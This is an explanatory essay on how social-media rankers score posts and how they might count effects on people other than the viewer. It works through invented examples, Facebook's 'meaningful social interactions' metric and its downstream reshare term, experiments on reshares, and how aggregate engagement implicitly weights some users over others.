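# Counting Effects on Other Users in Recommender Ranking

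## How one user's feed affects other users

A social media feed is an ordered list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, LinkedIn or X puts together separately for each viewer. Software called a ranker scores every available post for that viewer and sorts the posts by score. In most rankers, the score depends on how likely the viewer is to click, like, comment, reshare or keep watching. Platforms call these recorded actions engagement.

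Showing a post to one person can also affect others. The author may get a comment and feel encouraged to write again. The viewer may share the post with people who would not otherwise have seen it. If the post ridicules someone, that person may receive another insult. These effects on people other than the viewer are called spillovers. Platforms and researchers have tried to account for them with extra terms in the score, lower scores for harmful posts and changes to the interface, and some economists favor taxing them.

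### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Facebook (2021) explained its ranker through an invented user called Juan. When Juan logs in, the system gathers the candidates: every post that his friends, groups and pages have shared with him since his last visit, some older ones he never saw, and posts on which his friends have since started a conversation. This comes to more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Neural networks then predict, for each remaining post, how likely Juan is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

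$$V = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

Here each $Y$ is the predicted probability of one action, and each $w$ is that action's weight. The system sorts the posts by $V$, then makes a final pass to add some variety so that Juan does not get one video after another.

Other platforms do much the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from universities and seven large platforms. It describes the core of a ranker as typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Twitter published its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Its successor, X, released far more code in August 2026, and Slashdot reported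 that the release included the weights. An unofficial walk-through of that release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a predicted reply 5, and a predicted report to the moderators −234. The weights change often. By early December the weight on a like was 0.708, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

All of these are predictions about the viewer. Facebook's engineers wrote about defining "an objective function for Juan", and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes models that select content "you're most likely to engage with". The negative terms on X are also predictions of what the viewer might do, such as muting the author.

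The sum can also misestimate what the viewer wants. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's ranker treated outrage as interest. A better estimate of what Juan wants would fix this separate problem, but the score would still omit effects on everyone else.

### Externalities and the general score

Economists call an effect on others an externality when whoever makes the decision neither pays for the harm nor gets paid for the benefit. The British economist Arthur Pigou, who made the idea standard in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), mentioned the sparks from railway engines that damage the woods beside the line. Suppose one more train earns the railway 10 pounds but burns, on average, 14 pounds' worth of somebody else's timber. The railway will run it, leaving people as a whole 4 pounds worse off. Pigou's correction is to charge the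 railway 14 pounds for that train, which makes it internalize the damage, or bear it as its own cost. The railway would still run a train that earned 20 pounds and did the same damage. When the effect is beneficial, the correction is a bonus instead of a charge.

A Pigouvian adjustment is a charge or bonus of this sort, equal to the marginal effect on others: the effect of one more train, or of one more showing of a post. In a feed no money has to change hands, since the platform writes the score and can put the adjustment straight into it. The score of post $p$ for viewer $v$ then becomes

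$$S(p,v) = V(p,v) + \sum_{j \neq v} \lambda_j \, E[\Delta u_j(p,v)]$$

The first part, $V(p,v)$, is the value of the post to the viewer. The second part, the spillover term, covers everyone else. For each person $j$, $E[\Delta u_j(p,v)]$ is the expected change in that person's well-being if the ranker shows $p$ to $v$, and $\lambda_j$ is a welfare weight that sets how much a gain to that person counts relative to a gain to another. If every $\lambda_j$ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary ranker.

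No platform computes such a sum person by person. The closest public example is LinkedIn's description of its own objective, quoted in Social Media Today. It includes value to the member who sees the post, value to that member's network through "downstream effects", and value to the post's creator. These components cover authors and later readers, but there is no separate component for someone the post attacks.

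In a hypothetical example, Maya has three candidate posts. The first mocks a local baker by name for a collapsed wedding cake. The second is a comedy clip from an account with millions of followers. The third is a neighbor's first post, which shows a bicycle he repaired. A like has weight 1, a comment 4 and a reshare 6. We assume that the weighted sum fairly measures value to Maya and that everyone has a welfare weight of 1.

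| Post | Chance of like, comment, reshare | Value to Maya | Effect on others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of the baker | 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Comedy clip | 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 | 2.1 | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Neighbor's bicycle | 0.60, 0.25, 0.00 | 1.6 | +1.3 | 2.9 |

The effects on others come from these assumptions:

- **The baker.** There is one chance in ten that Maya adds a jeer, which costs the baker 10 units. A reshare brings jeers from elsewhere that cost another 4. The expected loss is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Against this, the author of the mockery enjoys a comment (1 unit each) and later readers enjoy a reshare (2 units each), together worth 0.6.
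- **The clip.** Its author will not notice one reaction more or less. Later readers gain 0.20 × 2 = 0.4.
- **The bicycle.** A comment is worth 4 units to the neighbor and a like half a unit, which makes 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3.

Ranking by value to Maya puts the mockery first and the bicycle last, while ranking by total value reverses that order. This result is fragile, because the clip would rank first if a comment were worth 2 units to the neighbor instead of 4. The platform can log Maya's clicks, but it has no record of what a comment meant to her neighbor or what a jeer meant to the baker.

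### The post that loses its place

Feed slots are scarce. On X, by the account in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a few thousand candidates compete for each feed, 50 survive the scoring and 35 appear. A post that gets a slot takes it from another post, so the effect of showing $p$ is really the effect of showing $p$ instead of the post $d$ that would otherwise have been there:

$$S(p,v) - S(d,v)$$

If Maya's screen has room for one post, choosing the bicycle over the clip adds 0.4 units, not 2.9. If the alternative were instead another newcomer's first post, and showing it would please its author just as much, the neighbor's gain in encouragement would equal the other newcomer's loss. The choice should then depend on which post Maya would rather see. A platform that gives newcomers a bonus and then reports how much more feedback the favored ones received is counting a transfer as a gain.

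Sorting by $S$ deals with this automatically if every effect is measured from the same baseline, such as an empty slot, and the effects of different posts add up without influencing each other. The second condition often fails, because a tenth comment does less for an author than a first one. X's model scores each candidate independently of the others, which makes the scores easy to store and reuse. Only later steps take other posts into account. One multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, mainly to keep a prolific author from crowding the feed.

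A hypothetical example in *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) shows how much a marginal effect can differ from an average one. There are two authors and eight viewers. Five viewers prefer the first author and three prefer the second, and an author who reaches fewer than four viewers in a period leaves. A ranker that gives each viewer the best match sends five to the first author and three to the second. The second author then leaves, so from then on three viewers get an author they like less.

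Suppose instead that the ranker sends the second author one of the first author's five viewers, who has almost no preference between the two. Both authors now reach four people and both stay. That viewer gives up a little, the first author loses some audience, and three other viewers keep what they wanted. The whole benefit comes from giving the second author a fourth viewer. Sending a fifth would do harm, because the first author would then reach only three people and quit instead.

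Boutilier and colleagues say that the model is unrealistic because the ranker knows everybody's tastes and breaking points, and no one can go to a rival platform. It still works as an argument against scoring each feed in isolation, since one counterexample is enough. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), the longer version of the paper, notes that theoretical models often assume that people's utilities "embody no externalities", meaning that a user cares only about the items that user receives.

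The effect also has to be causal. People who get many reactions tend to post again, but people who post well and often would get many reactions and post again in any case. LinkedIn's researchers met this problem when they tried to put a number on encouragement. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, defined an author's "feedback sensitivity" as the change in the probability of posting again that comes from one more unit of feedback:

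$$\delta p_i = P(\text{post again} \mid a_i + 1) - P(\text{post again} \mid a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the feedback author $i$ has already received. This is the right kind of quantity, a difference between two states of the world that differ in one reaction. Nobody ever observes both states for the same author, so the figure has to come from a model of past behavior. Tu and colleagues warn that hidden factors may drive posting and that they did not correct for them.

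### Who feels the effects

*Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) sorts the parties to a recommendation into users, content providers, the platform and society. For a feed, it helps to divide the people other than the viewer into slightly finer groups.

**Authors** feel the most direct effect, because feedback reaches them as a notification within minutes. Each additional piece of feedback has less value than the last. In LinkedIn's data, the first few reactions were associated with a larger rise in the chance of posting again than later ones were. Authors also compete with one another for attention. Milano and colleagues give the example of Spotify, where a large number of famous artists makes it hard for a new one to find listeners.

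**Later audiences** see a post because the viewer reshared it. This spillover can be negative, even though people pass on what they like. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a negative relationship between sharing and the quality of posts, strongest for posts with long share chains or high predicted downstream engagement. They also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which found that among the posts with the very highest reach, surveyed users rated a smaller proportion than average "good for the world" and a larger proportion "bad for the world". A spillover term that credits a post for every further view would therefore push some bad posts up. The term needs an estimate of what those views are worth, which can be negative.

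Later viewers also benefit in a less visible way. When a ranker tries an unfamiliar post on one person, the reaction improves its predictions for others. Boutilier and colleagues point out that those others may get most of the benefit, while the first person has to sit through the post if it is dull.

**People whom a post attacks** may never see it, and may not have an account. An ordinary ranker accounts for the harm to them only through its predictions of how the viewer will react. On X, the closest prediction is the chance that the viewer will report the post. The formula uses a separate prediction for each viewer, so an attack gets a heavy penalty in the feeds of viewers who would object to it, but almost none in the feeds of those who would enjoy it and are more likely to join in.

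**People whose norms or sense of status shift** are the most numerous group and the hardest to trace. A viewer who sees a cruel reply collect hundreds of likes may write a crueler one next week to someone who never saw the original. A viewer who compares her life with a stream of perfect holidays may post a more flattering picture of it, and her friends then compare themselves with that. Milano and colleagues list changes in social norms among the effects on society, along with effects outside the platform, such as falling herd immunity where misinformation about vaccines spreads. Some of these effects cannot go into the formula as written. For example, Boutilier and colleagues observe that fragmentation of the public is a property of what all users see taken together, and each user may care only about their own feed.

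### What a platform has reason to count

A platform has reason to prevent one user's feed from harming other users when that harm would make people less likely to keep using the service. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, is the metric that matters most to a platform's leadership, which would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small rise in retention.

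Platforms have a clear business reason to count feedback to authors. Encouraged authors post more, and their posts give others a reason to visit. LinkedIn's researchers argued for their term on these grounds. The same reason applies to reshares, at least where they bring people back. The business case for counting attacks is much weaker. Hate speech and partisan speech typically attract users more than they repel them, according to Cunningham, and platforms limit such material largely because of pressure from advertisers, the press, app stores, regulators and their own staff. How much an attack counts then depends on who notices it. Platforms have hardly any business reason to count slow changes in norms, unless the changes become a scandal.

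Even a platform with a reason to count effects on other users may undercount them, because its tests mostly measure only the people whose feeds are changed. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years and found that they used the service much less. On Twitter, these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day. This is the main evidence that ranking by engagement benefits platforms, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the tests measured only viewers and did not estimate effects on authors or peers. If Maya's new feed hides her neighbor's post about his bicycle and he gives up posting, comparing people like Maya with people who kept the old feed will not detect that he stopped. Statisticians call this problem network interference, and Tu and colleagues needed a special experimental design to get around it.

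Short tests can also miss spillovers. The tests that decide whether a change goes live typically run for one or two weeks. When YouTube lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. A spillover that occurs because an author quits and other people no longer see the author's posts is likely to take longer to appear than this effect on viewers.

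A platform's retention figures don't capture harm to people who are abused but stay because their friends and customers are there. They also miss harm to targets without accounts, who cannot leave. In both cases, the social and psychological harm may be large.

Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom move measures of attitudes, such as well-being or polarization, enough for a typical experiment to detect. Experiments of the usual size therefore cannot show whether these effects are absent or are tiny for each person but add up over a billion users.

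### Questions for each case

When judging any attempt to count spillovers, it helps a lot to know what its designers counted, how they estimated it, and how people responded.

Studies of these effects nearly always measure a stand-in for well-being. LinkedIn's model uses an author's further posting as the sign that feedback was valuable, on the assumption that people who find value in the platform keep creating. That seems mostly fair, but the model also gives full credit when someone posts more because the last reaction left them craving another. The choice of stand-in determines which people are counted and whether the total includes the loss to displaced authors.

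Estimates can come from patterns in past behavior, randomized experiments, software that classifies posts, or surveys, and they vary widely in strength. A correlation between feedback and posting is weak evidence that one causes the other. Surveys get closer to what people value, but few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, so any single post's score is very noisy.

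Once a ranking term goes live, people sometimes respond as its designers hoped and sometimes produce whatever the term rewards, which makes the term a worse measure of what it was meant to represent (a Goodhart effect). On X, for example, a predicted reply earns a post points, so some authors write posts to attract replies. In November 2026 X added labels for such posts, and its description of the reply label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." By early December the system was checking the labels as it built each feed. Mick, who follows the releases, thinks the penalty is probably in force, but one last switch is missing from the public code.

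## Facebook's ranking by the interactions a post provokes

X's discount for posts written to attract replies addresses a problem that Facebook ran into years earlier. In January 2018 Facebook began to rank its main feed, then called News Feed, by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which are the comments, reactions, reshares and messages that a post prompts between people. One part of the score, downstream MSI, was a spillover term that credited a post for what people further along a chain of reshares would do with it.

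Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021. The documents mainly describe the ranker Facebook used from 2018 to 2020, which it has revised many times since.

### Why Facebook changed its ranking

Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranker would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompted discussion. Posts by friends and family would also come ahead of posts by publishers and businesses. Because room in a feed is limited, publishers would lose some of their audience, and those whose posts drew few comments would probably lose the most.

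Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change with research suggesting that interacting with people is better for users' well-being than passively watching videos. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicized less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of the leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Original posts by ordinary people had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably quit an app that was bad for them.

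Both reasons favor the same ranking as long as the interactions are pleasant. A furious argument under a post helps reverse a fall in comments but does little for anyone's well-being.

### What each interaction was worth

The metric gave every interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

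Roughly, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. A photo or video could also make a message or reshare significant. The metric then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents, Metz gives a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's insult of five different words was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

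Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The staff also used experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how many more posts the authors would write. The points for a comment therefore already included some of its effect on the post's author.

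Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected that the surveys seemed not to ask about the content of posts or comments. This matters because the metric applied an average value to every comment. Suppose that most comments in 2017 were friendly, and that people truthfully rated them as valuable. A ranker that then favors posts that attract comments will prompt more comments, which may be much less friendly than the ones people had in mind when they answered.

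### Downstream MSI, step by step

So far the points cover only what the viewer does. With downstream MSI, as Hagey and Horwitz describe it, a post became more likely to appear in someone's feed if the ranker expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. The calculation can be pictured in four steps:

1. Predict what the viewer will do with the post, and convert this into points.
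2. Predict the chance that the viewer will reshare it.
3. Predict the points that a reshare would bring in from the people who see it, from the people who see their reshares, and so on.
4. Multiply the result of step 3 by the chance from step 2, and add it to the viewer's own points.

The following numbers are invented, and the model is simpler than anything Facebook would have used. Maya, the viewer from the earlier example, has two candidate posts. In one, her cousin shows a new kitchen. Maya has a 50 percent chance of liking it and a 25 percent chance of writing a significant comment. She will not reshare it, so the post scores 0.5 + 7.5 = 8.0 points.

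The other post is an article shared by a friend, with a misleading headline about a ban on wood stoves. Maya has a 10 percent chance each of liking it, commenting on it and resharing it without text, so it gets 0.1 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.6 points. If the ranking counts only Maya's own actions, the kitchen post scores much higher.

Now suppose that each reshare of the article reaches 50 people, of whom 2 percent write a significant comment and 1 percent reshare it in turn. On average, one reshare leads to one comment (30 points) and half a further reshare (2.5 points), or 32.5 points in all. The half reshare leads to half as much again, and so on down the chain:

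$$32.5 + 16.25 + 8.125 + \dots = \frac{32.5}{1 - 0.5} = 65$$

Maya starts such a chain with a probability of 10 percent, so the article gets a bonus of 6.5 points.

| Post | Maya's own interactions | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's kitchen | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Article about stoves | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.1 |

The article now ranks first, although Maya is less likely to interact with it. In the general formula for a score with a spillover term, the 6.5 points stand for the change in other people's well-being, but they can never be negative. The article gets 30 points for each comment even if the commenters insult each other.

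A few insults are enough to make ranking the article first the wrong decision. Suppose one in four of the later comments is an insult, and an insult does as much harm as a friendly comment does good. The average comment is then worth 15 points instead of 30, which lowers the bonus to 3.5 and the article's total to 7.1, so the kitchen post should rank first.

Chains also make the bonus very sensitive to small differences in the reshare rate. If 1.6 percent of the people who see a reshare pass it on, rather than 1 percent, the bonus rises from 6.5 to 17 points. A term like this is largest for posts with long chains. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024) covers about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the 2020 election. It found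 that misinformation spread more slowly than other posts and depended on a small number of active users, who passed it along in long chains.

### Time, comments and user surveys

At the end of January 2018, the company announced that people were spending roughly 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, a fall of about 5 percent (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*). This drop probably reflects earlier changes to the feed and so isn't good evidence for Zuckerberg's forecast about time spent, because the company reported it with its results for the last quarter of 2017, less than three weeks after the MSI announcement.

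Tests from August 2018 are better evidence. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform declined, the steep fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Metz cites a November 2019 internal note with similar findings on interactions and daily use, but it reports that time spent looking at the News Feed went up. The two accounts may rest on different tests or measures. In both, MSI did what the business wanted, at least for a while. But by April 2018 it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer made people open Facebook more often.

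Users were less pleased than one would expect from the number of comments. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Part of the change worked as Zuckerberg had promised. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. In Hagey and Horwitz's account, the harm from weighting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Facebook could have favored close friends without giving 30 points for a comment, and the multipliers for closeness were a move in that direction.

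### Publishers and parties adapt

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. BuzzFeed had published a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The list got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

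Mosseri had promised that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. This rule did not help much here, because a list can start a quarrel without asking anyone to comment.

BuzzFeed had reason to find fault with the ranker because it was losing readers. Facebook had announced that publishers would lose some of their audience, and BuzzFeed's traffic was 13 percent lower in the first half of 2018 than in the six months before. The news sites Breitbart and Topix lost about half of theirs. But Facebook's own researchers found evidence that supports Peretti. In a November 2018 memo, they showed that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. This is only a correlation (a shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments), but a publisher who wants clicks would draw the same lesson from it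 either way.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for a shift in its posts, which the team estimated had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

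The Polish party's claim is hard to judge because the 80 percent is its own estimate and the researchers did not name the party. Stars and Stripes (2021) carried a Washington Post report from Warsaw that included an outside check by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. Batorski found that after 2018, negative posts by the major Polish parties were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. That fits the complaint, but Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost an election and before MSI existed. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere.

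There is thus fairly good evidence that MSI rewarded anger, but only limited evidence of how much it changed any particular party. Insults and threats on public pages about politics in Spain rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but this adds little because the period began before the new ranking, with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017.

### Facebook's defense

Company spokespeople replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* printed a fuller statement, in which a spokesperson added that meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform is better for people's well-being than the alternative. The company argued to the Post that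 polarization is not rising everywhere Facebook is popular, as it would be if Facebook were the chief cause.

These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook divided the world. Its own data scientists had made a narrower charge, that the ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news because it gave publishers and political parties a reason to post angrier material. That can be true even if polarization has many other causes. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to admitting it when he told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find such cases and limit the damage.

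Facebook's metric rewarded posts that made people angry, even if nobody at the company wanted this, because it counted comments regardless of their content. Zuckerberg denied a profit motive, calling it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes content that makes people angry for profit, since advertisers do not want to appear next to it.

### Taking the downstream term out

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning reshares that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. In the example above, this would apply to friends of Maya who have no connection with whoever first posted the article. Facebook could do this without judging whether a post is false or hateful, but it would also limit useful posts that can spread through the same long chains, such as an appeal for a missing child.

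In the spring of 2020, Facebook gave downstream MSI itself less influence on civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false material. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a leaked launch note titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", so another prediction probably took its place.

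Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of posts. By her account of the April 2020 meeting, he was open to testing this but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly, and Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition is close to circular. Downstream MSI raised posts because they would produce more MSI, so removing it would be expected to lower MSI. If some of the lost interactions were quarrels under false articles, a fall in MSI might mean the change was working. Zuckerberg had reason to worry about engagement, which had declined in 2017, but MSI did not measure whether the interactions Facebook stood to lose were worth keeping.

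The limit to civic and health posts also left a gap. Facebook had to recognize such posts with a classifier, a program that sorts posts by topic, and in many of the countries most at risk of violence the classifier missed a lot of them. Those posts kept their bonus. An internal plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, set out to compare three remedies that work without a classifier:

- slowing down posts that move quickly along a chain of reshares
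- demoting reshares that are two or more steps from the original
- removing the downstream share term for all posts

Facebook planned to try each remedy on one percent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, with another one percent for comparison. The test would last a month and measure inflammatory content and misinformation as well as MSI. Facebook meant these remedies for crises, not everyday ranking. An employee commented under the plan that the company had already demoted distant reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen less inflammatory content.

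Staff also corrected the points. An angry reaction was at first worth five, like every other emoji. Facebook cut it to 1.5 and then, around October 2020, to zero. It also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. According to one internal document, staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction and consulted the communications department about which would be easier to defend in public. An angry reaction with a weight of zero no longer helped a post, but only a negative weight would have counted it as a harm.

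### An experiment without reshares

If reshares carry so much bad material, hiding them might make people less hostile toward the other political side. Guess and colleagues tested this around the 2020 US election and published the result in *Science* in 2023. The study was part of a joint project between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and outside academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the study's design. About 14.6 million adult US users saw an invitation, and 1.3 percent consented to answer five surveys and share their Facebook activity. The researchers randomly assigned participants to their usual feed or to one without reshared posts from friends, groups or Pages. According to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, the experiment ran from September 24 to December 23.

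According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the proportion of political news in people's feeds fell by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources, which made up only 2.6 percent of the average feed, fell by 30.6 percent. People also spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook, calculated from the numbers Iyer gives, and did not move significantly to other platforms.

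The researchers found that removing reshares had no significant effect on participants' polarization, trust in the media, belief in various factual claims, confidence in the election or support for political violence. Reshares had included real news, and participants without them knew less about the news. This effect was not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

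This counts against the idea that a few months of seeing reshared posts makes the average adult more polarized. It is much weaker evidence about MSI as a spillover term. The experiment changed what some viewers saw, while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. If a party had made its posts angrier to suit the ranking, both groups would have received the angrier posts, and this network interference would have hidden the shift. Either feed could also still show a Page's original post that had risen because of predicted reshares. In November 2020, in the middle of the experiment, Facebook adjusted its ranking to favor better news sources, so the control group's feed differed somewhat from Facebook's usual one.

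### Facebook's ranking since 2021

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company had made almost the same argument for civic and health posts a year earlier. It was now also reducing the amount of political content in people's feeds, whatever its quality.

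Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 American news organizations from 2016 to February 2025. Reactions to their posts fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, although the organizations were not posting less. The drop was much larger than any after the changes of 2018 and 2020. Over the same years, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, went up. Reactions are an imperfect substitute for views, which outsiders cannot count, but the contrast makes it likely that Facebook was showing people less news. Low-quality outlets lost the largest share of their reactions, but good outlets also had large losses.

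In January 2025 Meta stopped limiting the reach of civic content. Reactions to news then rose, especially to news from low-quality outlets, but Talaga and colleagues' data cover only the first few weeks after the change.

Much less is public about Facebook's ranking in 2026. There seems to be no public account of how much weight it now gives a comment or a reshare, or of whether a post still gets credit for interactions further down the chain of reshares.

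## Whose interests a ranking objective counts

The points a platform assigns to likes and comments set how much each action counts relative to the other. When the platform adds up those points across its users, the total also gives some people more weight than others. Someone who leaves fifty comments a week adds far more to it than someone who reads everything but rarely reacts. Whether this changes anyone's feed depends on how the platform uses the total.

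### When the weights cancel out

Suppose a platform wants to maximize a weighted sum of the value that its users get from their feeds:

$$W = \sum_i w_i V_i(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is user $i$'s feed, $V_i$ is its value to that user, and $w_i$ is a positive welfare weight. If the platform can choose each feed separately, and no feed affects anyone else, it maximizes the weighted sum by maximizing each $V_i$. Multiplying $V_i$ by a positive weight does not change which feed has the highest value, so every set of positive weights leads to the same feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* calls this kind of matching "fully local", because the recommendation for one user does not depend on the recommendation for another.

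Adding up engagement is harmless in this situation, at least for fairness between users. The heavy commenter and the quiet reader each get the feed they will react to most, so the company never has to decide which of them matters more.

The weights matter when one decision affects several people. With spillovers, for example, a ranker that counts a neighbor's pleasure at getting a comment has to weigh it against the viewer's boredom. Even without spillovers, one decision can affect many people, because platforms typically use the same points for everybody and train their prediction models on everybody's pooled reactions. They also test a change on a sample of users and launch it if the average result is good, even if some people's feeds get worse.

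Dev and Ingrid are two invented users of a platform. Dev comments all the time, while Ingrid reads a lot and rarely reacts. The platform has to choose one setting for both of them, favoring either long articles or posts with lively arguments in the comments. A like is worth 1 point and a comment 4. We also assume that we know how satisfied each of them is with a week on the platform, on a scale from 0 to 10 that means the same for both.

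| Setting | Dev's engagement | Ingrid's engagement | Total | Dev's satisfaction | Ingrid's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 30 likes, 20 comments = 110 | 2 likes = 2 | 112 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Articles | 30 likes, 16 comments = 94 | 4 likes, 1 comment = 8 | 102 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 12.5 |

The platform launches the arguments because total engagement is higher. Dev gains 16 points of engagement and half a unit of satisfaction, or 32 points per unit. Ingrid loses 6 points of engagement and three units of satisfaction, or 2 points per unit. Adding up engagement gives Dev's satisfaction 16 times the weight of Ingrid's. That ratio comes entirely from the two users' habits, and nobody at the company chose it.

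If the platform could rank the two feeds separately, Dev would get arguments and Ingrid would get articles, and the 16 would have no effect.

Comparing percentage changes in each user's engagement would reverse the decision, because the articles reduce Dev's engagement by 15 percent and quadruple Ingrid's. Using percentages is also a choice of weights, since starting from the first row, one point from Ingrid counts as much as 55 points from Dev.

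### Reading weights off past decisions

Governments face a similar problem with taxes, and they rarely publish their welfare weights either. Economists usually start from a set of weights and work out the best tax rates. With the inverse-optimum method, they instead start from the actual tax rates and find the weights under which those rates would be best.

For instance, suppose that raising taxes on top earners by a dollar would bring only 60 cents to the poor, because top earners would respond by earning or reporting less. If the government is content with its current rates, it must regard 60 cents for the poor as worth the same as a dollar for top earners. It therefore values a dollar for the poor about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as much as a dollar for top earners.

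The same reasoning works for launches. The platform accepted a loss of 3 units for Ingrid to gain 0.5 for Dev when it chose arguments over articles, so its weight on Dev must be at least 6 times its weight on Ingrid. If it also launched a change that gave Ingrid 2 units and took 0.1 from Dev, its weight on Dev can be at most 20 times its weight on Ingrid. An outsider could narrow the range further with enough past decisions.

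This inference assumes that the platform knew how each change would affect both users, had no better option, and cared only about their satisfaction. Platforms rarely meet the last condition. If the company chose arguments because Dev sees more ads when he argues, the ad revenue would show up as a high weight on Dev's satisfaction. The inferred weights are best read as the ones that would justify the decision, and people can then ask whether anyone would defend them.

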